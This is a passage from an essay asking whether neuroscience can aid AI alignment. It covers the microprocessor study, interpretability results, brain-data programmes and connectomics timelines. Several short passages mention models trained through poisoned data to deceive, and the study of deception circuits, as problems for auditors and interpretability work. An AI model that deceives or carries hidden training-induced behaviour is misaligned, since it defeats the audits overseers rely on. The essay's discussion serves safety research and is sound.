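3. Neuroscience therefore has little to teach about networks that researchers can study directly.

The claim about access is true for people who study open-weight models and for staff at AI companies, but not for outsiders who study closed models. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether observing a network leads to understanding it, and on whether neuroscience could contribute anything besides explanations of networks.

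### Neuroscience's methods on a fully observable chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what observation can achieve by treating a computer chip as if it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the state of every transistor and change any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

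They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The addition is done by a circuit called an adder, which is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. A method would succeed if it led towards this description.

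In one experiment, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, and matters to a game if the game needs that circuit while it starts up. A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that behaved like these transistors might still conclude that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

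Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, much as neuroscientists compare a visual neuron's firing with an image. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. The five shown in the paper play no direct part in setting the brightness, and their apparent sensitivity to it probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

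Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Most pairs in a sample of 64 were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Weak correlations can have this effect because they add up. If N units each vary by the same amount and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about four times. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often take it as a clue to how the cells interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

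Averaging the activity within regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. Chang and colleagues looked for Granger causality, a predictive link, between mouse neurons. On the chip, the same method correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running the game Pitfall.

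The researchers then used all the transistors at once. They approximated each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of six underlying signals,

activity ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆h₆,

where the h's change over time, the w's are fixed for each transistor, and none is negative. Some of the six signals closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information. The researchers had also picked the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

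An algorithm sorted some of the chip's transistors into types by their connections. It picked out those that store a value and those that mostly reverse a signal. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal what the circuits compute.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from a chip to a brain. Brains have far more specialised parts, and neurons have many more inputs than transistors. The simulation covered only the start of each game and ran too slowly for anyone to play. Breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation. The chip was easier to study in other ways because it is small and behaves the same way every time.

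The study refutes the idea that enough data will produce understanding on their own. It does not show that data are unnecessary, because the researchers needed the chip's wiring diagram to simulate it. It also gives the objector a new argument, because if neuroscience's methods fail on a fully observable chip, AI researchers have reason to doubt that the same methods will explain a language model.

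### What the study left out

The team broke transistors but did not systematically drive small circuits with chosen inputs. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that doing so could have worked. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then identify the logic gates, then the adders. A one-bit adder has three inputs (two digits and a carry), so eight tests describe it completely. An adder for eight-bit numbers has 17 inputs, and a simulator could still run the 2¹⁷ (131,072) tests it needs. The experimenter could then use the wiring diagram to assemble the pieces into the engineers' description of the chip.

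This strategy depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins, because testing every combination of settings for 3,510 switches would be impossible. NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows whether a brain can be divided into a hierarchy of modules as a chip can, and the same doubt applies to language models.

A month after the microprocessor study, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues gave a different diagnosis in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They argue that researchers should break a behaviour down into its component processes before looking for those processes in the brain. They draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr compared explaining perception through neurons alone to explaining flight by studying only feathers.

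Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Many researchers concluded that the monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues use this inference as their example of what goes wrong. They object that it requires a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understands anything. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with a unit that is active when a model lies, because the unit might respond to any text about lying, including an honest summary of a crime novel.

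Their advice would have helped less with the chip. Studying Donkey Kong closely reveals the game's rules, but those rules are in the game's program, and the chip runs other programs just as well. Behaviour is a better guide to a system that has evolved or been trained for the task.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the microprocessor result as a sign that the field needs a formal definition of success. It proposes that a description of a network should preserve both the function and how the network computes it. One of its examples is the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies. For 1,024 measurements, the direct method takes about a million multiplications (1,024²), while the fast method takes on the order of 10,000 (1,024 × log₂ 1,024). Both give the same answer, so a description that only matches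 inputs to outputs would not distinguish them.

Timothy Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that even a correct description may be too long for anyone to grasp. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. They suspect that brains are similar, and that the rules of development and learning are therefore much easier to understand than the connections and responses those rules produce.

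*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes such an explanation as containing the network's architecture, training objective and learning algorithm. According to the review, the explanation also includes the training data, which are not compact, so an account of vision might have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Shorter descriptions may exist, since only certain sets of weights work well and researchers might discover what those sets have in common.

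Knowing the learning rules is not enough to tell whether a model is safe. Suppose a company trains two models with the same code, but one dataset contains a few thousand bad examples that teach its model to deceive. An auditor could not tell the models apart from the code and would have to examine the data, the behaviour or the weights. Lillicrap and Kording's view is therefore more useful for designing a new system than for checking a finished one.

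### How much full access explains in language models

For years, interpretability researchers have had the access that neuroscientists lack, with mixed results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an open model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation for this one narrow kind of sentence involved 26 heads, or 18 percent of the total.

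In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to which they had full access. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit claims that He, Wu and colleagues certified in 2026 were also narrow, each about a particular task.

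Some explanations also seem correct at first and later fail. The Transmitter describes interpretability illusions, in which a simplified picture of a network's activity accounts well for its behaviour on the training data but fails on data of a different kind. It also reports that researchers can change a network's output in a specific way by editing weights outside the part that earlier tests had identified as responsible. Both problems arose in networks that researchers could observe completely.

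Access helps, since nobody could have traced these circuits from a model's chat responses alone. But understanding has grown much more slowly than access. The objection that neuroscientists know little because they can't observe enough of the brain depends on the two rising together.

### What a few electrodes revealed

Neuroscientists have also had the opposite experience, seeing very little and still learning something useful. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would seek out a small electric current in certain parts of the brain. Robert Heath reported similar effects in people in 1963. These researchers used a few electrodes, each much larger than a neuron, and had none of today's software, but they found places where a current acts as a reward. Later experiments found such places in other vertebrates.

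Neuroscientists have been able to work out what brain regions do partly because brains are modular. The substantia nigra, a midbrain region involved in movement and reward, has the same location and much the same function across people, and even across species. Genes set much of the brain's long-range wiring before birth, so a function cannot easily move elsewhere. In an artificial network, training can put a function almost anywhere or spread it over many layers. Brains may therefore be easier to interpret than language models at the level of regions.

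This kind of knowledge is coarse. An electrode that makes a rat press a lever shows where a reward signal acts, but not what the rat would do in a new situation. Jonas and Kording add that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas and generally do not know how an area's outputs depend on its inputs. AI researchers also have coarse controls, such as the activity pattern that made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

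### What each research programme is waiting for

The objection's conclusion depends on neuroscience being useful only for explaining how networks compute. Some alignment researchers instead want to learn about people, such as why most of us care about others. No one can find the brain's mechanism for this in a language model's weights. An objector can reply that books and conversations already contain far more information about what people value than any brain recording. That is a good reason to doubt that brain data would teach a model which actions people approve of, but a weaker objection to using the data to study how a brain comes to have values at all.

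*NeuroAI for AI Safety* by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, the main survey of the field, covers proposals that range from borrowing methods from neuroscience to building detailed models of brains. These proposals vary widely in how much they depend on new measurements.

| Programme | Measurement it waits for | What current trends offer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving neuroscience's methods into interpretability | None | Possible now for anyone with a model's weights |
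| Training AI models on brain data | Long, detailed recordings from people | Coarse scans now; about 100 single neurons at a time |
| Reverse-engineering innate drives | Wiring, cell types and chemical signals of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Mouse wiring possible in the 2030s; no plan for people |
| Digital twins of whole animals | Spikes from most neurons during natural behaviour | Larval zebrafish around 2033; mouse after 2040 |
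| Human whole-brain emulation | Complete wiring, synaptic strengths and learning rules | Wiring perhaps in the 2050s; no date for the rest |

**Borrowed methods.** He and colleagues propose analysing artificial networks at Marr's three levels, with different tools for each, and use deception as an example. A researcher would ask when a model deceives and what the deception achieves, then how the model represents what is true and what it says, and finally which units and weights are involved. This approach needs no new brain data, so the observability gap does not affect it. The microprocessor study is a more serious problem, because several of the borrowed tools failed in it. But in an artificial network, researchers can check each result by changing the units and running the model again, and discard tools that give wrong results.

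**Training on brain data** means adjusting a model so that its internal activity resembles a brain's, in the hope that it will also generalise like a person. There is some evidence that a modest version works. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) trained an image network to make its representations more like those recorded in mouse visual cortex, and the network became more robust to noise in the images. It is unknown whether anything similar would work for judgement or honesty, and the brain data would have to come from people.

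Brain scanners can collect such data without surgery, but each point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Probes in surgery record about 100 neurons for 20 minutes at most. Counting 200 measurements a second for each neuron, that is

100 × 200 × 1,200 = 24 million measurements,

about as many values as Llama 3.1 405B produces for three tokens. Implants last longer, but few people have them. The programme can start with scans, and current trends will not supply large single-neuron datasets from people for decades.

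**Innate drives.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to know how the brain produces social instincts. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge of the world. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built by genes and supplies drives such as hunger and fear. It works somewhat like a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Engineers who build an AI that learns like a brain will have to choose its reward function, and Byrnes thinks understanding the human one could help them make the AI care about people.

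Byrnes made the case for wiring maps in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. The circuits he wants mapped suit connectomics better than the cortex does. If genes build these circuits, they should be similar in different individuals, so researchers could learn about other brains from a map of one. The circuits are also small. The mouse hypothalamus takes up only a few percent of the brain, about the share that the American BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan by 2028. But the programme's two largest projects are mapping other regions.

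The human hypothalamus has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, equal to eight mouse brains or 4,000 times the largest human map so far. Twenty fast electron microscopes would need about 32 years to image it. The hypothalamus also relies heavily on neuropeptides, chemical signals that partly explain why wiring predicted so little in the worm. Byrnes's programme therefore needs molecular labels and stimulation experiments as well as a map. It is also useful only if future AI systems have reward functions similar enough to the brain's for the findings to transfer.

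A digital twin of an animal's brain and body would imitate how the animal senses and acts, including in situations that today's AI systems handle poorly. Current twins, such as the model of the MICrONS mouse, cover one region and one kind of stimulus. A full twin needs recordings from most of the brain while the animal behaves naturally. For the larval zebrafish, the trend in information rate reaches that level in 2032 or 2033, although today's fastest recordings use paralysed fish. For the mouse, even slow imaging of every neuron would not be possible until about 2040 on the fastest trend, and only if someone solves the problem of light scattering.

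Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope that emulated people would be easier to trust than an unfamiliar kind of AI, or could do alignment research faster than living scientists. Mapping the wiring alone would take about 300 billion hours of proofreading if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons took 3.5 hours, as it did for the experts who corrected the human cortex map. If the total cost per neuron keeps halving every five years, a map of a human brain will cost $100 billion around 2057.

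A finished wiring map would still lack the rules by which synapses change. An emulation without those rules might react plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form lasting memories. To discover the rules, researchers would need to watch the same synapses in fine detail over hours or days, but the microscopes that show enough detail require dead tissue. Researchers cannot predict from published trends when that measurement will be possible.

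### Could brain data make AI more dangerous?

The same data could help companies build more capable AI. If the cortex uses an efficient learning algorithm and a connectome helps someone work it out, nothing would restrict the discovery to safety research. Most connectomics teams publish their data, so they could not control who used it.

Byrnes proposes studying the brain's drives before its learning algorithm, since a reward function does little to make a system more capable. This works only if researchers can separate the two, and a whole-brain map would include both. However, recent AI progress has come much more from computing power, data and engineering than from new findings about brains, so one more dataset would probably speed it up only slightly.

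The worry that brain maps could make AI more capable also conflicts with the claim that neuroscience is too slow to matter. A map that arrives too late to make AI safer will usually arrive too late to make it more capable. Critics can hold both views only if AI developers need less of the data than safety researchers do. That is possible, because a rough idea of a learning algorithm might be enough to build a working system, while a safety researcher would need to know in detail how the system behaves.

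### Whether the data will arrive in time

A programme that depends on new brain data helps only if

year the data exist + years to turn them into a method < year the method is needed.

Getting from a brain recording to its main results can take years. Researchers recorded the MICrONS mouse in 2018 and published the main results in 2025, with most of the proofreading still to do. With the same seven-year delay, a zebrafish recording made in 2033 would produce its main results in 2040, and researchers would still have to turn those results into a way of making AI safer.

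Nobody knows when safety researchers will need answers, but which neuroscience programmes are worth funding for alignment depends on that date. If they need answers by 2031, only borrowed methods and training on coarse scans can deliver anything. A deadline of 2040 would leave time for a map of the mouse hypothalamus and perhaps a first digital twin of a zebrafish. Human emulation would need a deadline well after 2050. AI progress at Anthropic is speeding up, by METR's estimate, whereas the number of neurons in electrode recordings takes years to double.

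AI could also speed up neuroscience by taking over proofreading, which would shorten the years-long delay between a recording and its results. It would speed up the physical steps less, because technicians would still have to fix, slice and image the tissue. The chemical preparation of a whole human brain would probably take weeks even with unlimited equipment. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would first test the whole process on mice, and would have to start again with another animal each time a test revealed a missing measurement.
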